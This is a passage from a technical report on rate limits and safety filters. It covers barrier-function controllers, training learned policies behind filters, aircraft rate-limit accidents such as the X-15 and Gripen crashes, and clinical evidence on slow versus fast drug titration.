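softmin(z_1, …, z_N) = −(1/ρ)·log Σ_i e^(−ρz_i).

This smooth function lies below the true minimum by at most log(N)/ρ, so the combined barrier is slightly stricter than necessary. In the largest example, with 13 constraints and ρ = 10, the gap is at most 0.26. Because only one constraint remains, the controller can compute the solution with a formula instead of a quadratic program solver.

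The simulations show the benefit of merging the barriers. In one, a ground robot drove towards 2,500 random goals among obstacles, with no limits on its motors. When each constraint had its own barrier, the quadratic program had no solution at some point on 103 of the routes, though some of these failures were minor and caused no safety violation. In another simulation, with motor limits, the robot with separate barriers hit an obstacle after 1.24 seconds. It had entered a region from which no permitted action could avoid the collision, and its motors reached their limits before the impact. The robot with the merged barrier avoided the collision. Rabiee and Hoagg concede that in such a simple case, more cautious settings would also have saved the robot with separate barriers, much as a lower γ saves the trolley.

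Under their theorem, both the state and the action stay within their limits if the model is correct and the system starts inside the smaller set that the merged barrier defines. The action must also affect each safety constraint after a fixed number of differentiations. They single out as a limitation the assumption that û can influence the merged barrier wherever that barrier is at zero and would not rise by itself. They say designers can often check this numerically.

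This assumption is especially important for rate limits. Rabiee and Hoagg explain that the method extends to them if the dynamic stage has at least one more layer, so that u' also becomes part of the state, but their examples limit only the size of the action. On the trolley, the distance barrier would require harder braking while the rate-limit barrier would require softer braking. These effects can cancel in the merged barrier, leaving û with no influence. A calculation for the trolley shows that this can happen only where γu is at least about r. The designer therefore still has to choose γ to suit the actuator when using the merged barrier.

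### Backup controllers

All the methods described so far need a barrier that suits the actuator, and finding one for a complicated system is hard. A backup controller avoids much of this work. The designer supplies one simple controller known to bring the system to rest somewhere safe, and the filter repeatedly simulates what would happen if that controller took over now.

For the trolley, the backup is to brake at the full limit, and the backup set contains the states in which the trolley is stationary short of the wall. A state is acceptable if the remaining distance is at least the stopping distance. At 1 m/s and r = 0.5, the filter need not intervene until the trolley is one metre from the wall, compared with two metres for the linear barrier. The simulation has to start from the current speed and obey the rate limit. Treating u as part of the state and w as the new action meets both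 requirements, because the rate limit is then an ordinary magnitude limit on w.

*Soft-Minimum and Soft-Maximum Barrier Functions for Safety with Actuation Constraints* (Rabiee and Hoagg, 2023) proves a safety guarantee for this approach. The controller shifts smoothly from the filtered action to the backup action as the margin shrinks, and it applies the backup action outright if the quadratic program has no solution. The theorem assumes that the backup controller never exceeds the actuator's limits and that it keeps the system in the backup set forever once the system is there. The system must also start in a state from which the backup succeeds.

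The computer checks the simulated path only at intervals, so the theorem requires an extra margin to cover the gaps. This margin is half the sampling interval (the time between checks), multiplied by the fastest rate at which the state can change and by the steepness of h. With checks every 0.1 seconds, the trolley needs a margin of about 6 centimetres. Without the margin, the theorem guarantees only that a system that reaches the edge of the acceptable region will be back within the region no more than one sampling interval later.

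A single backup controller may not be enough. In one of Rabiee and Hoagg's examples, an inverted pendulum starts 2.7 radians from upright and leaves the safe set because its only backup controller fails from that state. Simulating further ahead doesn't help, because the backup fails however long it runs. Rabiee and Hoagg therefore extend the method to several backups and accept any state from which at least one of them works.

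Whether a suitable backup exists depends on the system. A trolley's backup can be to stop, but for a patient who depends on a vasopressor, switching off the pump may be as dangerous as an overdose. The pump's designer would first have to find a dose that is safe to hold indefinitely.

### Training a policy behind a filter

Designers can train a learned policy that runs behind a filter in two ways. They can treat the filter as part of the environment, which leaves the learning algorithm unchanged, and the policy learns the filter's effects from experience. Or they can build the filter into the policy as a final layer, so that the learning algorithm can calculate how a change in the requested action would change the filtered action.

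Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, compared the two for filters that replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. They proved that, under mild assumptions, the best achievable long-run reward is the same for both. The two differ in how easily training reaches it.

The difficulty is called action aliasing. If the trolley may go no faster than 0.5 m/s, requests for 0.6 and for 6 both become 0.5 and earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't distinguish a request that was nearly right from one that was far off. If the filter is inside the policy, a small change in either request leaves the filtered action unchanged, so the gradient used to adjust the network is zero in that direction. If the filter is in the environment, the critic, the part of the learner that estimates long-run reward, has to learn from data that such changes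 make no difference.

In experiments by Markgraf and colleagues, aliasing did more harm when the filter was inside the policy. When the filter is in the environment, the usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, so that a request for 6 is penalized more than one for 0.6. Markgraf and colleagues devised a similar penalty for filters inside the policy. With it, these filters matched or beat filters in the environment that used the usual penalty, across a range of tasks. The choice of penalty thus seems to matter at least as much as where the filter sits.

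The finding is relevant to rate limits because the clipping limiter is also a nearest-action filter. If the pump is off, requests for 0.1 and 0.8 both produce a dose of 0.05. A tighter limit clips more requests, so a policy can learn less from their size.

Markgraf and colleagues define an action as safe only if some policy could satisfy the constraints forever after, and they consider only states where such an action exists. The trolley's problem at x = 0.5 therefore can't arise with the filter they analyse, but it could when training with a cruder filter. Their theoretical analysis also leaves out widely used algorithms such as PPO, which modify the basic gradient.

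### When the model is wrong

Every barrier guarantee above relies on equations that predict how the action will change h. Suppose the floor slopes slightly and the trolley's true motion is x' = u + d, where d is an unknown push of at most D. A filter that enforces u ≤ γ(1 − x) then ensures only that h' ≥ −γh − D. The margin h can fall to −D/γ, which puts the trolley D/γ metres past the wall's position.

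Slow actuators increase the possible overshoot because they require a smaller γ. For a push of 0.05 m/s, the overshoot can reach 5 centimetres with γ = 1, 10 centimetres with γ = 0.5 and 50 centimetres with γ = 0.1.

If the designer knows D, the filter can enforce u ≤ γ(1 − x) − D, which restores the original guarantee. The worst push also makes the permitted speed fall faster, so γ must be at most r/(u_max + D). With r = 0.5 and a top speed of 1 m/s, the filter starts limiting the speed about 2.2 metres from the wall instead of 2.

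An error in the rate limit can be more serious. Suppose the filter assumes braking of 0.5 m/s² and steps in at 2 metres, but worn brakes deliver only 0.2 m/s². The trolley needs 2.5 metres to stop, so it hits the wall even if it brakes fully as soon as the filter steps in. The linear barrier's factor of two is enough only if the brakes have at least half their assumed strength, and the square-root version has no margin for weaker brakes.

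The feasibility test doesn't catch such errors, because it takes its values of a, b and r from the same model. Autenrieb and colleagues certify the test against rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic, but they state that the certificate doesn't cover errors in the dynamics, the estimate of the current state or the actuators' response to commands. It also doesn't cover what happens between samples.

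With a learned model, D is usually an estimate too. An engineer can measure a neural network's prediction error on test data, but the resulting bound may not hold in states that are rare in the data. These often include states near the edge of the safe set, because whoever collected the data presumably tried to avoid the edge. If D holds with 99% probability, the guarantee holds with at most 99% probability.

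A plain rate limiter guarantees only a delay, much less than a barrier filter does, but it needs no model of the system. If the filter's model fails, the trolley may approach the wall too fast, but a working rate limiter behind the filter will still keep the commanded speed from jumping.

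## What happened when aircraft controls reached their rate limits?

Pilots have lost control of several aircraft after the control surfaces, the moving parts that steer an aircraft, reached their rate limits. A surface at its rate limit lags behind the command, and a late correction can strengthen the motion the pilot is trying to stop.

When the nose swings up and down, the pilot moves the stick to bring it level. Engineers measure how late a repeating motion is as phase lag, in degrees, with 360 degrees to a full cycle. A correction with 180 degrees of lag arrives half a cycle late, when the nose has swung to the other side, so it pushes the nose further from level.

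The controller's reactions and the aircraft's own response always use up some of those 180 degrees, and the remainder is the phase margin. *Phase compensation of rate limiters in unstable aircraft* (Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson, 1996) gives a typical margin of 45 degrees for the Gripen, a Swedish fighter that is unstable without its control computers. For a pilot absorbed in a precise task, the US National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) suggests about 25 degrees. If rate saturation adds more lag than the margin allows, the swings can grow. When the pilot's own corrections sustain the swings, engineers call them a pilot-induced oscillation. It can be a mild annoyance, or it can endanger the aircraft and crew (Klyde, McRuer and Myers, 1995, *Unified Pilot-Induced Oscillation Theory Volume I*).

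Klyde and Mitchell explain in *Investigating the Role of Rate Limiting in Pilot-Induced Oscillations* that designers add rate limits in software to keep actuators from reaching their physical top speed, which could damage the hardware. An actuator at its physical limit also loses much of its ability to follow fast commands. The software limit avoids that loss but adds phase lag of its own.

### How much lag a saturated limiter adds

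Let the requested surface angle be a sine wave of amplitude A and frequency ω, in radians per second. The request changes fastest as it passes through zero, at a rate of Aω. If Aω is no greater than the rate limit V, the limiter has no effect. If Aω is well above V, the surface is always moving at its maximum rate, up or down, and its position traces a triangle wave. Klyde and Mitchell, following earlier work by Hanke, derive the lag from this shape:

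1. Half a cycle lasts π/ω seconds. In that time the surface travels from its lowest to its highest position at speed V, so its amplitude is πV/(2ω).
2. Dividing by A gives the ratio of the surface's amplitude to the request's, K = (π/2)·V/(Aω).
3. The surface turns round only when it meets the request, because until then the limiter is still catching up. By that time the request has passed its own peak and fallen to KA. A sine wave at an angle φ past its peak has the value A·cos φ, so cos φ = K.

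The added lag is therefore arccos K.

The formula applies once the limiter is fully saturated, at an Aω of about 1.86V, where the lag is already 32 degrees. So when a pilot's fastest request grows from V to 1.9V, the added lag goes from zero to more than the whole 25-degree margin. In an example from the National Research Council, a pilot working close to the limit uses up that margin by moving the stick only 10 to 20% further. This is like suddenly adding a 0.12-second delay to an aircraft whose own delay is about 0.1 seconds.

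### The X-15's first flight

On 8 June 1959 the test pilot Scott Crossfield flew the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, for the first time, in an unpowered glide with the automatic pitch damper off. Just before landing, the nose began to swing up and down severely, about once every 1.9 seconds (3.3 radians per second). The horizontal stabiliser, the tail surface that controls pitch, could move at no more than 15 degrees per second. Its position in the flight record traces a triangle wave.

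The table applies the formula to a range of amplitudes that Klyde and Mitchell use as examples.

| Requested amplitude (degrees) | Fastest requested rate (degrees per second) | Added lag (degrees) | Equivalent delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 20 | Small; formula doesn't apply | Small |
| 9 | 30 | 38 | 0.20 |
| 12 | 40 | 53 | 0.28 |
| 15 | 50 | 62 | 0.33 |

In the last three rows, the stabiliser swings 7.1 degrees each way because its amplitude, πV/(2ω), doesn't depend on the commanded amplitude, A. If the pilot pulls harder, the lag increases but the stabiliser doesn't move any further.

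In an analysis that ignored the rate limit, Klyde and Mitchell found that the X-15 met the top standard on most handling measures and was not susceptible to pilot-induced oscillation by any criterion they applied. The predicted frequency of instability was 5.3 radians per second, well above the observed 3.3. In 1995 the US military standard for flying qualities still didn't cover actuator rate limits, according to Klyde and colleagues.

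The National Research Council found extensive rate limiting in almost all recorded severe oscillations of this kind. That alone doesn't show that rate limiting caused them, since an oscillation that begins for another reason can grow until the control surfaces reach their rate limits. The X-15 is stronger evidence of causation because the aircraft appeared sound until the analysis included the rate limit.

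### The same oscillation without a pilot

*Effect of Actuator Saturation on Pilot-Induced Oscillation* (Nguyen, Lowenberg and Neild, 2021) models the X-15's pilot as multiplying the error in pitch by a fixed number, the gain, to get the requested stabiliser angle. Without a rate limit, the control loop is stable up to a gain of 7.1, but with the limit of 15 degrees per second, a lasting oscillation becomes possible at a gain of 2.4.

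At gains between 2.4 and 7.1, the model can either settle or oscillate indefinitely, depending on the size of the disturbance. In a simulation at a gain of 2.41, a small disturbance died out, but a larger one 15 seconds later started an oscillation that never stopped. In another run, the model was already oscillating at high gain, and it continued until the gain had fallen below 2.4.

A faster actuator didn't raise the threshold of 2.4, because the lag depends on V/(Aω), so doubling V allows the same oscillation at twice the amplitude. The faster actuator does help, though, because a larger disturbance is then needed to start the oscillation.

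Nguyen and colleagues found a similar jump in a model of the Space Shuttle *Enterprise*, which had oscillated during a landing test in 1977. With the longest delay they considered, 0.4 seconds, the response to the same stick motion could lag by either 22 degrees or 177 degrees. A brief disturbance switched the model from the smaller lag to the larger one. The larger lag then persisted until the stick's amplitude had fallen from 15 degrees to 3.9 degrees, so a pilot who halved the stick motion would have seen almost no improvement.

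### HAVE LIMITS

In 1997, students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School measured the effect of rate limits in flight, in a project called HAVE LIMITS. Three pilots flew nine sorties in an NT-33A, a jet whose computers can make it handle like other aircraft. They followed pitch and roll commands on a display while flying three simulated configurations. The students tested seven rate limits on the elevator, which controls pitch, from 10 to 157 degrees per second. Klyde and Mitchell report the results.

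Configuration 2D was stable and responded quickly without feedback. No pilot reported an oscillation, even when the rate limit was 10 degrees per second. Its average handling rating at that limit was 5 on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best and 10 means uncontrollable. With a limit of 30 degrees per second, it flew slightly better than with no added limit, because the limit softened an abrupt initial response.

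Configuration 2DU had the same dynamics as 2D as long as nothing saturated, but its airframe was highly unstable and relied on feedback for stability. Every reduction of the rate limit produced at least one divergent (growing) oscillation. In one run with the limit at 20 degrees per second, a small oscillation began after about three seconds and was growing by the ten-second mark. The safety pilot took over at about fifteen seconds.

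The third configuration, 2P, was 2D with an extra filter. It already had some deficiencies without a rate limit, and lower limits gave it a slight tendency to oscillate.

The usual demand on the elevator didn't predict which configuration would fail. Without an added limit, the elevator moved slower than 20 degrees per second for almost 90% of a 20-second run with 2D and more than 90% of one with 2DU, so an engineer who set a limit from the 90th percentile of past demand would have judged 2DU the safer of the two. But 2DU needed its rare fast movements to keep from diverging. With the limit at 20 degrees per second, the elevator couldn't make them in time, the aircraft moved further from where it should have been, and the demand rose until the elevator was saturated for most of the run. The formula for the largest recoverable disturbance describes the same effect.

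### Why some tests missed the problem

In a later study, nine pilots flew a ground simulator. Seven of them flew 2DU with a limit of 20 or 30 degrees per second (Klyde and Mitchell give both figures), and six lost control in divergent oscillations. The seventh flew it twice without reaching the limit, because he controlled the aircraft more gently than anyone else. Klyde and Mitchell point out that if he had been a manufacturer's chief test pilot, his experience might have persuaded the company to build the aircraft.

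An undemanding task can also hide the problem. *Limited Investigation of the Effects of Elevator Rate Limiting and Stick Dynamics* (Peters, Tom and colleagues, 1996) reported 15 flights in a modified Learjet. Three pilots approached 300 feet to one side of the runway and corrected just before landing. Even with elevator limits as low as 5 degrees per second, they routinely landed where they should, because they made many small pitch corrections before large errors developed. At the lowest limits they complained of a weak pitch response, and any oscillations were small and slow.

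Peters and colleagues concluded that rate limiting doesn't necessarily cause pilot-induced oscillations, which agrees with the results for 2D, and that the task was too easy to expose the aircraft's faults consistently. The pilots said the handling was worse than they had rated it. Their ratings depended largely on how well they had performed the task. They expected turbulence or a steep approach to reveal the problem.

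### The YF-22 and the Gripen

A YF-22, the prototype of the F-22 fighter, crashed in 1992 after a pilot-induced oscillation. Klyde and Mitchell list it among the events that involved rate limiting, but the National Research Council names a second contributor, a stick that became more sensitive the further it was moved. The Council calculates that if the outer part of the stick's range is three times as sensitive as the part around neutral, and the loop becomes unstable when its overall gain rises by half, the pilot can make it unstable by moving the stick only a third farther than the point where the sensitivity changes. Such a stick also commands faster surface movements, so the two faults can occur together. The crash is therefore weaker evidence about rate limits alone than the X-15 or 2DU cases.

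Sources disagree about which Gripen crashes involved rate saturation. Klyde and Mitchell refer to two by the early 1990s, whereas Nguyen and colleagues name the 1993 and 1999 crashes. The investigators' reports and other accounts support the following answer.

| Crash | Were the surfaces too slow? | Did pilot and aircraft oscillate? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 1989, Linköping | Probably | Yes |
| 8 August 1993, Stockholm | Yes | Yes |
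| 20 September 1999, Lake Vänern | Yes | No |

The 1993 crash is the best documented, because Sweden's accident investigation board (SHK) reconstructed it from flight recordings in *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993). At an air display over central Stockholm, the pilot was leaving a slow turn at about 300 km/h and 270 metres. He briefly moved the stick fully to the right, and the aircraft rolled faster than he expected. When he reversed the stick, the control surfaces began moving at their maximum rate. The delay between stick and response grew, and the aircraft began to oscillate in both roll and pitch. It was uncontrollable about 2.5 seconds after it began to leave the turn. The pilot ejected unhurt, but a woman on the ground spent about three weeks in hospital with burns.

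The Gripen had a light to warn the pilot when the control surfaces reached their rate limits. The software delayed all warnings by about a second to reduce false alarms from certain sensors, and nobody had analysed how the delay would affect each warning. By the time the light came on, the pilot no longer had enough control to recover. The pilot couldn't feel the problem through the stick either, since it moved just as freely whether or not the surfaces could keep up.

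Simulations by Saab, the manufacturer, had already shown that pilots gave ratings worse than 8 when the wing surfaces were at their rate limit for more than about 2% of a task. Saab's simulator also understated the danger. When landing in similar turbulence, three test pilots had average stick activity of 14, 24 and 11 in the real aircraft, and 10, 7 and 2 in the simulator (SHK gives no unit). SHK attributed the difference to the simulator's simpler visuals, lack of motion and lower stress. It recommended that Saab consider adding real flights with realistic tactical tasks to its checks of new control software.

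In the 1999 crash, a Gripen flew through the turbulent wake of another during a mock dogfight, according to SHK's *Olycka med en JAS 39 Gripen ur Skaraborgs flygflottilj/F 7* (2002). The pilot was commanding an angle of attack of 20 degrees, but the wake reduced it to 5, so the control system moved the control surfaces to raise the nose. They were halfway to full deflection when the disturbance faded, and they couldn't move back fast enough. The angle of attack shot up to about 45 degrees. The control system recovered at about the moment the pilot ejected, but the aircraft was already diving steeply at low altitude.

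Here the automatic controller made the correction, which became hazardous because the control surfaces moved too slowly. SHK found that the control system had worked as designed. Nguyen and colleagues are therefore right that surface rates mattered in the 1999 crash, though it wasn't a pilot-induced oscillation. The paper they cite for the crash dates from 1996, so they may have meant the 1989 crash.

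The evidence for the 1989 accident is less direct. SHK's 1993 report attributes the first two crashes to faults in the control system and notes how similar they were. Aeroseum's *The Gripen*, from a Swedish aviation museum, says investigators found that the pilot and the control system had come to oppose each other. FlightGlobal reported that slow control surfaces had delayed the response to extreme stick movements and that the resulting oscillations had led to the loss of two aircraft. Stein's 1989 lecture also treated the accident as a problem of rate limits.

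### Limiters that reverse sooner

An ordinary limiter adds lag because its output keeps moving towards the request after the request has turned round. A phase-compensated limiter reverses sooner. Klyde and Mitchell describe three designs:

- In the late 1980s, US Navy engineers wrote a rule that reverses the actuator whenever it is at its rate limit and moving in the opposite direction to its command. A similar filter proved sensitive to noise and tended to build up an offset, and fixing these problems made it more complex.
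- Saab feeds the limiter's behaviour back through a low-pass filter, so that the output reverses almost as soon as the input does. Fast components of the command bypass this stage. The filter adds some delay of its own.
- DLR, the German aerospace centre, shrinks the command before it reaches the limiter, by the amount the limiter would have shrunk it anyway. The limiter can then follow without added lag. DLR calculated the reduction from the sine-wave formula and showed in flight that the method also works for a wide range of other inputs.

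Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson report that Saab's filtering method greatly improved stability margins, and the Gripen's production software includes it. But Klyde and Mitchell call such filters a "patch", because the control surface still can't move any faster.

The infusion pump example shows where the offset comes from. Suppose the dose is 0.3 and rising towards a request of 0.8 when the request drops to 0.6. An ordinary limiter keeps raising the dose, because 0.3 is still below 0.6. A limiter that follows the Navy's rule lowers the dose to 0.25, further from the request. The timing of a correction may matter more than the exact surface angle in an oscillating aircraft, but the dose of a drug itself matters, so the same change could do harm.

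### Integrator wind-up

Many controllers add up past errors so that a small, persistent error eventually produces a large enough correction. During saturation, this sum keeps growing even though the actuator can't respond to it. This growth, called integrator wind-up, delays the reversal even further.

Suppose the pump's controller adds 0.1 to its requested dose at every five-minute step while blood pressure is below target, and subtracts 0.1 while it is above. The limiter lets the actual dose change by only 0.05 per step. After ten steps from zero, the request is 1.0 and the dose is 0.5. If the pressure then rises above the target, the request falls to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 over the next three steps. All three values are still above the dose, so the dose keeps rising for 15 minutes after the request starts to fall, and reaches 0.65.

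The usual remedy is to feed the actuator's actual output back to the controller. If the controller resets its stored request to the applied dose after every step, the stored value is 0.5 when the pressure crosses the target. The next request is 0.4, and the dose falls to 0.45 immediately. This doesn't remove the lag that the limiter itself causes.

### Which results apply to learned policies

The lag formula depends only on the request and the limit, so it applies to a neural network as much as to a pilot. The 1999 crash and the X-15 model with a fixed gain both show that a rate limit can cause trouble without any human error or surprise. The contrast between 2D and 2DU should also hold for a neural network, since it comes from the airframe. A policy that stabilizes an otherwise unstable system plays the same role as 2DU's feedback, no matter how well it performs when nothing saturates.

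The human results don't give thresholds for policies, because the handling ratings, the 25-degree margin and the six losses of control among seven pilots all depend on human reaction times and technique. A policy may react faster than a pilot, which leaves more phase margin, but it may also request larger and faster changes, which saturate the limiter sooner.

Designers can also train a policy with the limiter in place and show it the last applied action, an advantage the test pilots lacked. Such a policy might learn to control 2DU as gently as the one pilot who never reached the limit, but it might not if training rarely produces disturbances large enough to saturate the actuator. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, can also wind up much as an integrator does. Seeing the applied action makes it possible for the network to learn to avoid windup, but doesn't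 guarantee that it will.

In all these accidents, corrections came too slowly, whereas in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes an automatic system repeatedly made slow changes in the wrong direction. To find failures caused by slow corrections, a tester has to disturb the system hard enough to saturate the limiter and then check whether the system settles. At a gain of 2.41, the X-15 model would pass any test that used only small disturbances.

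## What does drug titration show about changing a dose slowly?

Doctors often change a drug's dose slowly on purpose, and researchers have compared slow schedules with fast ones in real patients. Doctors also do something that a plain rate limiter doesn't, which is to check the patient between steps. They call the procedure titration:

1. Start with a dose low enough that few patients react badly to it.
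2. Wait until most of its effect has appeared.
3. Check the patient for whatever the drug might disturb, such as blood pressure or kidney function.
4. Raise the dose by one step, hold it or lower it, depending on the check. Then wait again.

*Practical approach to the safe use of cannabidiol*, a guide to treating epilepsy that resists other drugs, explains that if side effects become troublesome, the doctor can raise the dose more slowly or reduce it for a while, then resume increasing it once they subside. The goal is the lowest dose that works, which differs between patients, so the doctor doesn't know at the start what the final dose will be.

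Whether to start at a low dose and increase it slowly depends on the drug. *Drug therapy management in patients with renal impairment* suggests considering how likely a low dose is to fail and a high dose is to be toxic. For most antibiotics, it recommends starting at the normal dose, because too little may not cure the infection and may breed resistance. For statins and blood pressure drugs, which rarely have to work quickly, it recommends starting low and going slowly.

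### How much effect is still to come

A drug's half-life is the time the body takes to eliminate half of it. On a constant dose, the amount in the body rises until elimination matches intake, a condition called steady state. The level gets halfway there in one half-life, three quarters of the way in two, and 97% in five. *Oral delivery of peptides and proteins* puts the time to steady state at about four to five half-lives.

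Each increase in dose therefore takes effect gradually. Suppose the dose rises by equal steps, τ half-lives apart, and the effect is proportional to the amount of drug in the body. A step taken n intervals ago still has a fraction 2^(−nτ) of its effect to come. Just before the next step, the latest step is one interval old, the one before it two intervals old, and so on. In a long climb, the effect still to come, measured in steps, is

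q + q² + q³ + … = q/(1 − q), where q = 2^(−τ).

| Time between steps (half-lives) | Effect still to come just before the next step (steps) |
|---|---|
| 1/4 | 5.3 |
| 1/2 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.03 |

Suppose the infusion pump changes the dose every five minutes and delivers a drug with a half-life of 20 minutes. The dose starts at 0 and rises by 0.05 per step, and harm begins when the effect reaches the level that a constant dose of 0.7 would eventually produce. Just before the sixteenth step, the dose is 0.75, but the effect is only what a constant dose of about 0.5 would eventually produce. If a nurse then holds the dose at 0.75, the effect still passes the harmful level about 46 minutes later. The pump can therefore stay within its rate limit and still reach a dose that will cause harm if held, before any harm appears.

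Holding the dose is not enough here, but lowering it works. If the nurse lowers it by 0.05 at every step, the effect peaks at about 0.56. Smaller steps don't help if they come proportionally more often. During a long series of increases, steps of 0.025 every two and a half minutes leave slightly more of the effect still to come than steps of 0.05 every five minutes.

A schedule that is slow enough for one patient may be too fast for another. A patient who clears a drug half as fast has twice the half-life, according to the formulas in *Pharmacokinetics in children with chronic kidney disease*, if the drug spreads through the body in the same way. Dose steps spaced one half-life apart for a patient with healthy kidneys are then only half a half-life apart, which raises the outstanding effect from 1 step to 2.4 steps. Each step also eventually changes the drug level by twice as much, so the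 outstanding effect is nearly five times what it would be in the patient with healthy kidneys.

Slow titration also delays the full dose. If a doctor raises a dose in eight steps, each five half-lives apart, the last step comes 35 half-lives after the first. When a severe infection makes that delay unacceptable, doctors may instead give a loading dose, a large first dose that brings the drug to its target level at once.

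### Drugs that are safer when the dose rises slowly

Delay can also have causes other than half-life. Lamotrigine, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, can cause a rash, which in rare cases develops into Stevens–Johnson syndrome or toxic epidermal necrolysis, in which the skin detaches. These severe reactions usually begin two to eight weeks after the first dose, according to *Lamotrigine‐Associated Toxic Epidermal Necrolysis in a Southeast Asian Female*. By then, a patient on a fast schedule could already be taking the full dose.

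A higher starting dose of the epilepsy drug lamotrigine seems to make a rash much more likely. *A Case of Toxic Epidermal Necrolysis Caused by Lamotrigine* cites figures for 3,071 patients, of whom 1% developed a rash after starting at 25 mg, 9% at 50 mg, 12% at 100 mg and 38% at 200 mg. The recommended schedule for adults is now 25 mg every other day for two weeks, 25 mg daily for the next two, and then increases of 25 to 50 mg every one to two weeks. *Trigeminal neuralgia*, a guide to treating a severe facial pain, reports that severe rashes have fallen to between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 patients since doctors adopted slow titration. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in practice may have contributed. For example, doctors also learned that valproate, another epilepsy drug, slows the body's breakdown of lamotrigine and raises the risk. The same guide warns that the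 slow schedule makes lamotrigine unsuitable for patients who need fast pain relief.

Starting a drug slowly can prevent an immune reaction to it. *Idiosyncratic Drug-Induced Liver Injury* describes experiments with penicillamine, which causes an autoimmune illness in some animals. Two weeks on a low dose completely prevented the illness, but one week wasn't enough. Spleen cells from the protected animals transferred the protection to other animals, which indicates that the immune system had become tolerant of the drug. The review adds that slow titration reduces such reactions to lamotrigine but doesn't eliminate them.

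Slow titration can therefore help by giving the doctor time to see a problem and by giving the body time to adapt. Without someone watching, a rate limiter provides only the second benefit, and only if the body adapts to the drug and the limit suits the speed of adaptation. The penicillamine result suggests that being somewhat slow may achieve little.

Milder side effects show a similar pattern. *Efficacy and tolerability of perampanel in patients with seizures* pooled studies of another epilepsy drug, whose dose doctors raise by 2 mg at a time. When the increases were at least two weeks apart, 12% of patients stopped taking the drug because of side effects, compared with 30% when the increases were closer together. But the slower schedule didn't clearly keep more patients on the drug, since the shares still taking it were similar on both schedules (56% and 58%).

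*Association between initial 30‐day cumulative clozapine dose and risk of agranulocytosis* used Japanese patient records to study clozapine, an antipsychotic. It found the fewest cases of agranulocytosis, a dangerous loss of white blood cells, among patients who received the least clozapine in their first month. Raising the dose slowly and keeping the final dose low both reduce the first-month total, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of speed. The researchers considered it premature to define a safe titration rate from such data.

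### Lowering an opioid dose

After long use of opioids, the body tolerates high doses and reacts badly to their removal, so the danger often comes from lowering the dose. *Association of Dose Tapering With Overdose or Mental Health Crisis* (Agnoli, Xing and colleagues, 2021) compared patients whose doses fell with patients whose doses didn't. According to the American Pharmacists Association's *Patients on high doses of opioid analgesics risk overdose when tapering*, the study covered more than 113,000 patients who had taken higher doses for at least a year, and it defined a taper as a cut of at least 15% within 60 days. Overdoses were 68% more common among patients who tapered, and mental health crises were more than twice as common. Psychiatric News (2021) reports an absolute difference of about three to four events per 100 patients per year.

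For each additional 10 percentage points in a patient's fastest monthly dose reduction, the overdose rate was 9% higher and the rate of mental health crises was 18% higher. If those effects compound, a patient whose dose falls by 40% in a month has about 1.3 times the overdose rate and 1.6 times the crisis rate of one whose dose falls by 10%. But Agnoli and colleagues caution that less rapid tapers also carried risks, in a passage reproduced on the reference site Drug War Facts. Every group whose dose fell by more than 10% a month had worse outcomes than the slowest group.

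The harm also seems to last. Fenton, Magnan and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering*, followed 19,377 patients and compared the second year after a taper began with the period before it. Overdose or withdrawal episodes were 57% more frequent in that second year, and mental health crises were 52% more frequent. Comparing patients with their own past controls for many fixed differences between people, but whatever led to the taper could also have contributed to the later harm. For example, a doctor may cut the dose after seeing signs of addiction.

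By contrast, the more recent *Association Between Opioid Dosage Tapering and Opioid Overdose* found a benefit from tapering in adults who had only recently begun long-term, higher-dose treatment. Those who started tapering within three months had fewer overdoses over the following year, and initial cuts of 20% to 40% were associated with a 60% lower risk. These patients had spent less time on high doses than those in the earlier studies, so they may have adapted less. The groups also differed in other ways, and neither result comes from a randomised trial.

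### When slow titration costs lives

The best evidence that raising a dose slowly can harm patients comes from heart failure, which doctors treat with several drugs that improve survival but can lower blood pressure too far, strain the kidneys or raise potassium. *Safety, tolerability and efficacy of up-titration of guideline-directed medical therapies* (2022) reports on the STRONG-HF trial, which tested whether doctors were raising the doses too cautiously. The trial randomly assigned 1,078 patients leaving 87 hospitals in 14 countries to either usual care or a fast schedule with close follow-up.

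On the fast schedule, patients went to half the recommended dose around discharge and to the full dose two weeks later, if each check allowed it. Cotter, Deniau and colleagues (2023) set out the rules in *Optimization of Evidence-Based Heart Failure Medications After an Acute Heart Failure Admission*. Doses of two of the three drug classes stayed the same if systolic blood pressure fell below 95 mm Hg, potassium exceeded 5.0 mmol/L or a measure of kidney function dropped below 30. The dose of the third class, beta blockers, stayed the same if a blood marker of heart strain was more than 10% higher than before discharge. Patients had visits at one, two, three and six weeks.

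| Result | Fast schedule | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Full dose of renin-angiotensin blocker by day 90 | 55% | 2% |
| Full dose of beta blocker by day 90 | 49% | 4% |
| Full dose of mineralocorticoid receptor antagonist by day 90 | 84% | 46% |
| Death or readmission for heart failure by day 180 | 15.2% | 23.3% |
| Any adverse event by day 90 | 41% | 29% |
| Serious adverse event by day 90 | 16% | 17% |

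The fast schedule prevented one death or readmission for about every 12 patients. The safety board ended the trial early because the difference was larger than expected. Trials that stop for that reason tend to overestimate the benefit, and the 95% confidence interval was already wide, from 2.9 to 13.2 percentage points. The patients and doctors also knew which patients were on the fast schedule.

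Patients on the fast schedule also had more visits and ended up on much higher doses, while most patients in usual care never reached full doses of two of the three drug classes. The trial therefore supports fast titration with frequent checks over slow titration that often stalls. It didn't test raising doses just as fast without the checks.

The checks evidently held many doses down. Two weeks after discharge, only 43% of patients on the fast schedule had prescriptions averaging at least 90% of the recommended doses. Among patients on that schedule, Cotter and colleagues found that each additional 10% of the recommended dose was associated with an 11% lower risk of death or readmission. This is much weaker evidence than the trial's main result. Patients with low blood pressure or more congestion got smaller doses because of those problems, so the dose partly reflected how sick the patient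 was. The same problem dominates the dispute over how fast to correct low sodium.

### How fast should doctors correct low sodium?

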